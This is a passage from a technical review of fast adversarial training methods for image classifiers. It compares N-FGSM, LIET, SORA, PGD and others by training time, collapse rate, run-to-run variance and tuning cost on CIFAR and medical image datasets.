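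| Free-AT, 12 replays | 27.0 min | 40.97% |
| PGD-5 | 28.3 min | 45.46% |
| GradAlign | 31.8 min | 36.42% |
| PGD-10 | 49.8 min | 45.38% |

PGD-5 matched PGD-10 in 57% of its training time, and PGD-2 came within 1.3 points of it in 31%. A comparison that uses only PGD-10 as its multi-step baseline would leave out both of these faster options. On CIFAR-100, PGD-2 and FW-Adapt happened to take almost the same time. PGD-2 scored 21.99% in 15.3 minutes and FW-Adapt scored 21.64% in 15.1, so adapting the number of steps brought no visible gain over using two.

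The single-step baselines are suspiciously weak, though. GradAlign scored 36.42% here and 44.54% in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own AutoAttack test, and FGSM-RS scored 35.97% here and 42.80% there. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts started every run from a network already trained on clean images and held the learning rate constant for 15 epochs before cutting it. GradAlign failed at their usual learning rate, so they used a tenth of that rate for it. PGD-2's eight-point lead over FGSM-RS is therefore probably due as much to the training recipe as to the methods. The reported times also leave out the initial training on clean images, which is the same for every method, so including it would shrink the relative differences in time.

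### What extra time does for single-step methods

An equal-time test would give the faster methods more epochs. De Jorge and colleagues trained N-FGSM on a much longer schedule and found no catastrophic overfitting, but they did find robust overfitting, a more gradual problem in which robustness keeps improving on the training images but falls on the test images. The final network had a robust accuracy of 36.56%, against 48.12% with the usual 30 epochs. The best checkpoint of the long run reached 48.48%, so the extra training gained about 0.4 points. PGD-2 reached 49.58% in 30 epochs.

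GradAlign did not benefit from the longer schedule either. Its best checkpoint scored 47.86%, slightly below its 48.14% on the short schedule. De Jorge and colleagues also had to increase the weight of its penalty to prevent a collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion likewise found that training GradAlign for more than 30 epochs slightly reduced its robustness.

By contrast, FGSM-PGI scored 2.4 points higher under AutoAttack with the 110-epoch schedule than with the short one in Jia and colleagues' runs. Their two schedules also allow a comparison at nearly equal training time, which they don't make. FGSM-PGI's long run took 73 minutes and scored 49.00%. PGD's short run must have taken about 78 minutes, 5.2 times as long as FGSM-RS's, and scored 46.83%. FGSM-PGI, a single-step method, was therefore 2.2 points ahead in about the same time. The schedules had different shapes and peak learning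 rates, and the scores probably come from single runs, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

So extra training time improves FGSM-PGI by over two points but barely helps N-FGSM or GradAlign, at least with these recipes. Label smoothing and weight averaging might change this, because both can reduce ordinary overfitting. It isn't safe to assume either way whether a fast method will catch up if it trains for longer.

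No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare fast adversarial training methods at equal training time, although a small one could easily go unnoticed. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compares FGSM and PGD-7 when adapting pretrained networks to new datasets. PGD-7 took 4.0 times as long as FGSM on average, exactly the ratio expected from their pass counts, and FGSM's robustness was often close to PGD-7's. On the Caltech256 image set, for example, a Swin transformer trained with FGSM was 0.11 points less robust than one trained with PGD-7, and its clean accuracy was 1.54 points higher. But the study didn't equalize training times, so it doesn't show how PGD-7 would do with a quarter of the epochs.

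### Fixed budgets in general training research

Researchers who study ordinary training have more experience with fixed budgets. Kaddour and colleagues tested six methods meant to speed up language model training, giving each 6, 12 or 24 hours. The largest early gain came from layer stacking, which trains a shallow network first and then copies its layers to make a deeper one. The table shows its scores with a T5 model on a set of instruction-following tasks, where higher is better.

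| Budget | Ordinary training | Layer stacking |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 34.2 | 38.9 |
| 12 hours | 38.3 | 39.2 |
| 24 hours | 39.5 | 38.9 |

A researcher would have recommended layer stacking from the 6-hour results alone but rejected it from the 24-hour results alone. None of the six methods improved on ordinary training in the downstream tasks at 24 hours. The ranking of adversarial training methods could also depend on the time budget, so testing at one time limit is not enough.

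Kaddour and colleagues also repeated some runs without counting a method's extra work, to see whether it failed because that work took too much time or because the method didn't help. Two methods that choose which examples to train on still brought no clear benefit. An equal-epoch benchmark makes the same check for adversarial training, since it ignores how much compute each epoch takes. LIET's two-point lead over N-FGSM on that benchmark shows that its training rule helps when the extra pass isn't counted, but only an equal-time test can show whether the gain justifies the time the pass takes.

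Kaddour and colleagues compare runs from different machines by measuring the average time per training step on one reference machine and multiplying it by the number of steps. This removes the effect of background programs and lets several machines share the work. Methods such as FW-Adapt, whose time per step changes during training, would need a separate timing for each attack length.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) analyses the AlgoPerf competition, in which teams submitted training algorithms and the organisers measured how quickly each algorithm reached set targets on a range of tasks. The organisers chose not to use test-set targets to score submissions. This is a good rule for adversarial training too, because stopping when the test score reaches a target favours lucky runs. The competition also had separate rules for algorithms that need outside tuning and those that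 must choose their own settings during the timed run. Researchers who report an equal-time result should state which of these it measures. The analysis includes results with and without held-out tasks, so readers can see whether an algorithm's speed depends on the tasks its designers prepared for.

### A test of three methods at three budgets

An equal-time test could compare N-FGSM, LIET and averaged PGD, starting from Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results. After 100 epochs, these methods reach 47.77%, 49.99% and 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their training times, about 1,940, 2,605 and 7,027 seconds, are convenient budgets because each method already has a published score at one of them. The table shows how many complete epochs of each method fit into each budget.

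| Budget | N-FGSM | LIET | Averaged PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,940 s | 100 | 74 | 27 |
| 2,605 s | 134 | 100 | 37 |
| 7,027 s | 362 | 269 | 100 |

The experimenter would start by timing 1,000 batches of each method on one otherwise idle card, alternating between methods, and would then recalculate the table for that card. The network, data split, batch size and label smoothing could stay as they are in the benchmark, but three other settings would have to change.

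Each run needs its own learning rate schedule that reaches zero when the budget ends. The benchmark's peak learning rate of 0.1 may not suit runs of 27 and 362 epochs equally well, so experimenters should try the same three peak values for every method at each budget and use the validation images to choose among them.

**Weight averaging.** With the benchmark's decay rate of 0.9995, the average covers roughly the last 2,000 batches, or about five epochs. That is 19% of a 27-epoch run but only 1.4% of a 362-epoch run. Setting the decay rate to $\tau = 1 - 0.05/N$ for a run of $N$ epochs keeps this share the same across run lengths and gives 0.9995 at 100 epochs.

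**Checkpoint selection.** Mehouachi and Jabari explain that the benchmark picks its best checkpoint from both the ordinary and the averaged weights. At the longest budget, validating after every epoch would give N-FGSM 362 chances to find a good checkpoint and averaged PGD only 100. Validating 25 times in every run, at equal intervals, removes this advantage. Validation time does not count toward the budget.

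Running all nine combinations once takes 9.6 hours on a GPU as fast as Pan and Yao's. Three sets of trial runs and five sets of final runs would take about 77 hours, plus the time for AutoAttack. Adding PGD-2 as a fourth method would take another 26 hours and would be well worth it, since the benchmark has no multi-step method that takes little compute.

At equal epochs, averaged PGD ranks first, LIET second and N-FGSM third. The top of this ranking would change if LIET beat averaged PGD by more than 0.3 points at 7,027 seconds, where averaged PGD has its full 100 epochs. LIET would need to gain about 0.8 points from 169 extra epochs, which is possible if longer training helps it as it helped FGSM-PGI. The lower half would change if N-FGSM beat LIET at 2,605 seconds, but N-FGSM would have to gain more than two points from 34 extra epochs, which de Jorge and colleagues' long runs make unlikely.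 The most damaging result for single-step training would be a win for averaged PGD at the shortest training time, with only 27 epochs, because the single-step methods would then have lost their main advantage on CIFAR-10.

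## Repeated runs, failed runs and tuning

LIET's training time of 2,605 seconds on CIFAR-10 covers one successful run, so it leaves out failed runs and tuning. Repeating runs also takes time, but without repeats nobody can tell whether a gap between two methods is real or due to chance.

### How large a gap has to be

In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results, LIET leads FGSM-PGI by 49.99% to 49.89% under AutoAttack. Each score is an average over three runs, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.08 points. The standard error of the difference is

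$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15^2 + 0.08^2}{3}} \approx 0.10,$$

so the lead is one standard error. With so few runs, a 95% interval for the true difference goes from about −0.2 to +0.4 points, and either method could be the better one. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.10 points would need about 23 runs of each method, or 34 hours on Pan and Yao's machine. Three runs of each are enough for a gap of half a point.

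Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, the true value could be between half and six times the measured one. Pan's CIFAR-100 result has a standard deviation of 0.04 points because three of the four runs scored 27.13%. With slightly different penalty weights, the same method had standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.39 points, which are probably closer to the true value.

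Repeating the training doesn't show how much a score depends on the test images. Pan compared which images 16 healthy networks still classified correctly under AutoAttack and found an average rank correlation of 0.82 between pairs of networks. If that figure compares yes-or-no outcomes, two networks with about 50% accuracy disagree on roughly 9% of images. The gap between their scores would then vary by about 0.3 points from one set of 10,000 test images to another. A lead of 0.10 points on one test set is therefore weak evidence of a lead on new images, even after many training runs.

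### Averages over runs that collapse

Standard errors are misleading when each run either succeeds or fails completely, because the scores don't cluster around their average. For example, ELLE's CIFAR-10 score of 32.46% ± 25.27 probably comes from one collapsed run and two near 47%, so no run scored near the average. The usual 95% interval for the average would be −30% to 95%, which is meaningless.

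Teymourian and colleagues also report averages over three runs, and many of these averages hide failed runs. If one run scores $a$ and the other two score zero, the average is $a/3$ and the standard deviation, if it divides by the number of runs, is $\sqrt{2}\,a/3$, so the ratio of standard deviation to average is 1.41. If two runs score $a$ and one scores zero, the ratio is 0.71. Both ratios appear repeatedly in the results, so readers can estimate how many runs failed.

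| Dataset and network | Method | Reported AutoAttack score | Likely survivors | Their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | NuAT | 18.60 ± 19.21 | 1 of 3 | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10, SENet-18 | FGSM-RS | 27.49 ± 19.44 | 2 of 3 | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, SENet-18 | ZeroGrad | 14.32 ± 20.26 | 1 of 3 | 43.0% |
| TissueMNIST, ResNet-18 | ATAS | 28.40 ± 20.09 | 2 of 3 | 42.6% |
| TissueMNIST, SENet-18 | MultiGrad | 31.89 ± 22.50 | 2 of 3 | 47.8% |

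NuAT's failed runs seem to have kept about 5% accuracy, while other methods' failed runs kept almost none. NuAT averaged 18.60% on a ResNet-18 and 45.90% on a PreActResNet-18, but its one successful ResNet-18 run was about as robust as the PreActResNet-18 average. The choice of network may therefore affect how often NuAT fails more than how robust its successful runs are.

The opposite mistake is to leave out failed runs without saying so. For AAER on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Teymourian and colleagues report 43.96% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 23.13% under PGD-10, a weaker attack. Clean accuracy averages 33.03%. One normal run and two runs stuck at chance level (10%) would produce the clean and PGD-10 averages. The AutoAttack score must come from different runs or leave out the failed ones.

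A network can also fail without losing its robustness. On PathMNIST, two of the four networks trained with the multi-step method TRADES had 18.64% accuracy in every test, with or without an attack. That is the share of images in the most common class, so these networks gave the same answer for every image. Multi-step training can evidently fail too, and a rule for identifying failed runs needs to check clean accuracy.

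A better report would give the collapse rate and the average accuracy of the surviving runs. For ELLE, this would read "one of three runs collapsed; the other two averaged about 47%". Reporting only the median, 47%, would hide the failure. Authors should also state how they define a collapse and apply that definition to the ordinary weights, because weight averaging can keep a collapse from lowering the final score. Pan identified 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs in the benchmark's logs, out of 63 if the logs include all three runs of each method. Only ELLE and FGSM-RS have standard deviations above three points, so most of those collapses are hard to detect from the published scores.

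### Pan's weight resets

Pan's study of weight drift is one of the few that treats collapse as something to repair during training. The idea comes from an experiment with plain FGSM. Pan took 12 pairs of networks from around the time of a collapse, each pair consisting of the ordinary weights $w$ and the averaged weights $\bar w$, and tested points on the line between them:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar w + \alpha\,(w - \bar w).$$

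In the six pairs from after the collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% between the averaged and the ordinary weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every line, so reversing the change would do little to lower the loss that gradient descent minimizes.

Some warning signs appeared within the epoch. Over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell, the cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack dropped from 0.79 to 0.32. The images that the network classified least confidently lost their robustness first.

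Pan then built a single-step method that can return to its averaged weights. Its loss is

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(z_c, y) + \frac{\gamma}{B}\,\|Z_c - Z_a\|_* + m\,\|z_c - z_a\|_2^2.$$

The first term is the label-smoothed cross-entropy loss on the clean image. The vectors $z_c$ and $z_a$ are the network's outputs for the clean and the attacked image, and $Z_c$ and $Z_a$ collect them for a batch of $B$ images. The second term is a nuclear-norm penalty like NuAT's, and the third penalises the difference for each image separately. Both weights, $\gamma$ and $m$, increase during training.

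Two of this base method's four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. The other two averaged 50.67% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the average over all four was 29.1%. Pan's safeguard checks validation accuracy under PGD-10 after every epoch and replaces the ordinary weights with the averaged ones if accuracy is more than eight points below its best value so far. It makes at most five of these resets, at least three epochs apart. With this safeguard, the four runs scored 50.19%, 50.40%, 50.61% and 50.60%, an average of 50.45%.

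The resets clearly worked in one run. With a threshold of eight points, the program detected the collapse at epoch 19 and the run finished at 50.61%. With a threshold of ten, training was identical up to epoch 18, but the first reset came one epoch later. By then the averaged weights already included some of the damage, and the run finished at 7.94%. Resetting at epoch 18 without any detection gave 49.99%, so the averaged weights rescue the run.

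The evidence for the second rescue is much weaker. The safeguard acted in only one of the four runs. Another seed collapsed without the safeguard and succeeded with it, even though no reset took place, so something else must have differed between those two runs. It may have been the random numbers, since Pan notes that adding measurements during training changes them and therefore which seeds collapse. Even without this problem, the comparison is only two collapses in four runs without the safeguard against none in four with it. If the safeguard did nothing, a split at least this favourable would occur about one time in five.

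The unguarded run with that seed also failed in a way the safeguard could not have detected. Its validation accuracy under PGD-10 stayed high, at 59.2%, while its test accuracy under PGD-50 was 25.6%. Pan attributes this to the network memorising the validation distribution. But the two accuracies were measured with different attacks as well as on different images, so the longer attack may account for part of the gap.

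Adding the resets doesn't work for every method. Plain FGSM with resets reached 38.34%, little better than the 37.28% in the benchmark, because its averaged weights drift as well.

Pan's method leads LIET by 0.46 points on CIFAR-10, about 3.5 standard errors, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap. But LIET's score is the one published in the benchmark, which Pan co-wrote. Three new LIET runs would take just over two hours and show whether the published score holds on the same machine.

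### Expected time per usable model

If each run takes time $T$ and collapses with probability $q$, the chance that the first success comes on run $n$ is $q^{n-1}(1-q)$. The average number of runs needed is $1/(1-q)$, so the expected time per usable model is

$$\frac{T}{1-q}.$$

Pan's method takes 1.05 hours per run, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass methods and about 2 hours for PGD training. Without the safeguard, half of the base method's observed runs collapsed. At that rate, a usable model takes 2.1 hours on average, which is no faster than PGD training. The time is also less predictable, because there is a one-in-eight chance that the first three runs all fail.

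The formula assumes that nobody notices a collapse until the run has finished. If monitoring stops each failed run after a fraction $f$ of its length, the expected time falls to

$$T\left(1 + \frac{fq}{1-q}\right).$$

A collapse at epoch 19 of 100 gives $f \approx 0.2$, and a usable model then takes 1.26 hours. Restarting failed runs is therefore a reasonable alternative to preventing collapse if the failure is visible. The run with high validation accuracy would have continued to the end because its failure was not visible.

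By the same reasoning, a fast method still saves time if its collapse rate is below $1 - T/T_{\text{PGD}}$, or about 63% for LIET on CIFAR-10 if failures show only at the end of training. A fast method with a moderate collapse rate can therefore still be worth using, but its reported training time understates the average time needed to get a successful run.

The collapse rate itself is hard to measure with a few runs. Two collapses in four are compatible with any true rate from 7% to 93%, which puts the base method's expected time anywhere between 1.1 and 15 hours. If there are no collapses in $n$ independent runs, the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence solves $(1-q)^n = 0.05$, so

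$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs without a collapse | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 5.0% |

Pan gives the 53% figure for the guarded method. Showing that its collapse rate is below 10% would take 29 runs without a collapse, or about 30 hours. Pan relies instead on the observation that no healthy run dipped by more than 6.5 points, short of the eight-point threshold. This is good evidence that the program rarely resets healthy weights, but it doesn't show that the program catches every collapse.

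Most methods in the benchmark have only three runs per dataset. Even if none of the three collapses, the true collapse rate could be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Stability can be tested without AutoAttack, because the benchmark already measures PGD-10 accuracy on validation images during training. Running N-FGSM 29 times would take less than 16 hours, and if no run collapsed, the upper bound would fall below 10%.

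### Tuning as a cost

Trial runs add to the cost in the same way as failed ones. If someone makes $k$ trial runs and then trains $M$ usable models with the chosen settings, the expected time per model is

$$\frac{kT}{M} + \frac{T}{1-q}.$$

Pan lists 32 CIFAR-100 runs, and only four of them use the final settings. The other 28 varied the penalty weights, the attack's starting noise, the label smoothing and the reset threshold. At 1.05 hours each, those 28 runs took about 29 hours, as long as 15 runs of averaged PGD. Each final run takes about 0.9 hours less than a run of averaged PGD, so the time saved would exceed the tuning time only after 33 models.

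A later user of CIFAR-100 can copy the settings, but someone with a new dataset would need to search for a nuclear-norm weight, because the best value was 4.0 on CIFAR-10, 1.25 on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 on Tiny-ImageNet. Trying six weights once each would take 6.3 hours, and the time saved on training would make up for that after seven models. Pan also used an extra loss term on CIFAR-10 and switched it off for the other two datasets.

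Tuning can also inflate the final score. Pan reports AutoAttack scores for the trial runs but no validation scores for choosing the weights. If the test scores guided the choice, the CIFAR-100 result is slightly too high.

Tuning can cancel the time advantage of even $l^p$-FGSM, which has a single main parameter, $\beta$. Mehouachi and Jabari recommend a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, and they tried five values on CIFAR-10. Training once with each of five values takes as long as 5.1 FGSM runs, while one PGD run takes as long as 3.5. A user who needs a single model and has to search for $\beta$ would therefore save time by using PGD.

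### SORA's fixed settings

Teymourian and colleagues avoid this cost by using the same method settings for every dataset and network. SORA starts from uniform noise and moves each pixel value by a random amount between zero and an upper limit $\alpha^*$. To set the limit, it treats the loss along the attack direction as a parabola. If $g$ is the gradient before a step, $p$ its sign and $g'$ the gradient after the step, the ratio

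$$r = \frac{p^{\top} g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

is 1 where the loss is linear and smaller where the loss flattens out along the step. For a step of size $\alpha$, the parabola peaks at $\alpha/(1-r)$. SORA replaces $\alpha$ with a constant $\alpha_0$ and uses a running average $v$ of the ratio:

$$\alpha^* = \min\left(\alpha_{\max},\, \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\right) \quad \text{for } v < 1.$$

When $v$ is 1 or more, the limit is $\alpha_{\max}$. The gradient $g'$ comes from the backward computation that updates the weights, so SORA needs no extra pass. It applies each new limit to the next batch.

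SORA fixes $\alpha_{\max} = 2\varepsilon$, $\alpha_0 = 0.02$ and a rate of 0.05 for updating the average. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the limit starts to shrink only when $v$ falls below 0.68. This rarely happens on CIFAR-10, where SORA uses the maximum for nearly the whole run and so behaves much like a method with fixed random steps. On PathMNIST the limit changes constantly, and removing the adaptive limit cut accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%.

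The table gives AutoAttack scores with a PreActResNet-18, along with the forward and backward computations per batch. The perturbation limit is 8/255, except on TissueMNIST, where it is 3/255.

| Method | Forward / backward | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | PathMNIST | TissueMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORA | 2 / 2 | 43.83% | 21.56% | 15.38% | 35.54% | 47.06% |
| N-FGSM | 2 / 2 | 43.95% | 21.75% | 15.77% | 1.90% | 48.15% |
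| FGSM-RS | 2 / 2 | 42.48% | 0.00% | 14.95% | 1.03% | 0.12% |
| MultiGrad | 2 / 2 | 43.33% | 21.45% | 15.26% | 24.94% | 15.92% |
| GradAlign | 3 / 2 | 42.49% | 20.67% | 14.79% | 0.77% | 15.51% |
| ELLE | 3 / 2 | 40.63% | 19.70% | 14.29% | 34.60% | 42.67% |
| NuAT | 4 / 2 | 45.90% | 22.13% | 10.32% | 10.43% | 9.91% |
| PGD-2 | 3 / 3 | 42.30% | 20.72% | 14.79% | 40.84% | 46.75% |
| PGD-10 | 11 / 11 | 46.15% | 22.88% | – | 50.70% | 48.56% |

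These counts understate some costs. MultiGrad processes three noisy copies of every image at once, and GradAlign has to differentiate a gradient. ELLE takes about twice as long as SORA and uses three times as much memory.

SORA avoided severe failures in all 20 combinations of five datasets and four convolutional networks, always reaching at least 86% of the best single-step score. N-FGSM fell to 5% of the best score on PathMNIST. But in the 16 combinations without PathMNIST, N-FGSM never fell below 95%, so its worst result there was better than SORA's. On Tiny-ImageNet with a WideResNet-28-10, N-FGSM beat SORA by 16.58% to 14.31%, although SORA's clean accuracy was six points higher. The case for SORA over N-FGSM therefore depends largely on PathMNIST, with some support from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. SORA led there by 18.56% to 15.52%, but each score comes from a single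 run.

PGD-2 also works on all five datasets with fixed settings. It beats SORA on PathMNIST, though it needs one more pass per batch, and trails SORA by at most 1.5 points on the other four.

### Fixed settings or equal tuning budgets

Teymourian and colleagues chose SORA's fixed settings by testing 27 combinations on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and PathMNIST, and they used PathMNIST to choose $\alpha_0$ and the averaging rate. They therefore tuned SORA on the dataset where it has its largest lead. In the search, raising $\alpha_0$ from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered PGD-10 accuracy from 45.56% to 19.90%. The chosen setting then averaged 43.56% over three runs, two points below its search score. Picking the best of many noisy results often leads to this kind of drop.

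They also searched for better baseline settings on PathMNIST. The table gives accuracy under PGD-10.

| Method | Settings tried | Default | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 5 | 0.78% | 8.65% |
| ZeroGrad | 5 | 5.69% | 16.42% |
| AAER | 10 | 18.84% | 32.58% |
| N-FGSM | 7 | 18.84% | 37.08% |
| ELLE | 6 | 40.52% | 44.21% |
| SORA | 27 | 45.56% | 46.85% |

Tuning on PathMNIST nearly doubled N-FGSM's accuracy and raised ELLE's to match SORA's three-run average. But the best PathMNIST settings lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 48.73% to 39.84% for N-FGSM and from 45.10% to 40.70% for ELLE. Neither search found a setting that worked well on both datasets. The searches were small, though, and AAER's ten settings produced only three different results. Teymourian and colleagues used a default penalty weight of 1,000 for ELLE, although they mention that its inventors recommend 4,000 to 20,000 to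 avoid collapse. A weight of 4,000 gave 43.08% on PathMNIST and lost less than a point on CIFAR-10, so ELLE looks more sensitive in the main results than it needs to.

Testing with fixed settings shows how well a method would work for someone with a new dataset and time for one run. It also prevents authors from quietly tuning their own method for each test. However, the result depends on where the defaults came from. SORA's inventors tuned it for medical images, while N-FGSM's never did. A fairer test would use datasets that were not used to choose any method's defaults. TissueMNIST meets this condition for SORA, and N-FGSM is slightly ahead there. A comparison also needs to define which settings are fixed, since Teymourian and colleagues kept SORA's own parameters constant but changed the learning-rate schedule for all methods on the medical datasets.

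Giving each method the same tuning budget shows what it can achieve after a reasonable search. The budget should be set in hours or passes, not trials, because five trials of PGD-10 take far more computation than five of N-FGSM. Methods with one parameter have an advantage under a small budget, which is fair because they are easier to tune. The main difficulty is choosing the range of values to search, because someone who knows a method well can pick a narrow range that already contains a good value.

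On PathMNIST, multi-step training does better than N-FGSM on an equal budget. Seven trials of N-FGSM use a total of 14 passes per image per epoch, and the best trial reached 37.08% accuracy under a PGD-10 attack. One run of PGD-10 training without tuning uses 11 passes, and its accuracy averaged 54.47%. This supports Teymourian and colleagues' argument that a fast method may not be fast if it needs a hyperparameter search. On CIFAR-10, good defaults exist, so N-FGSM needs only one run. It reaches 48.73% with two passes, compared with 50.60% for PGD-10 training with 11.
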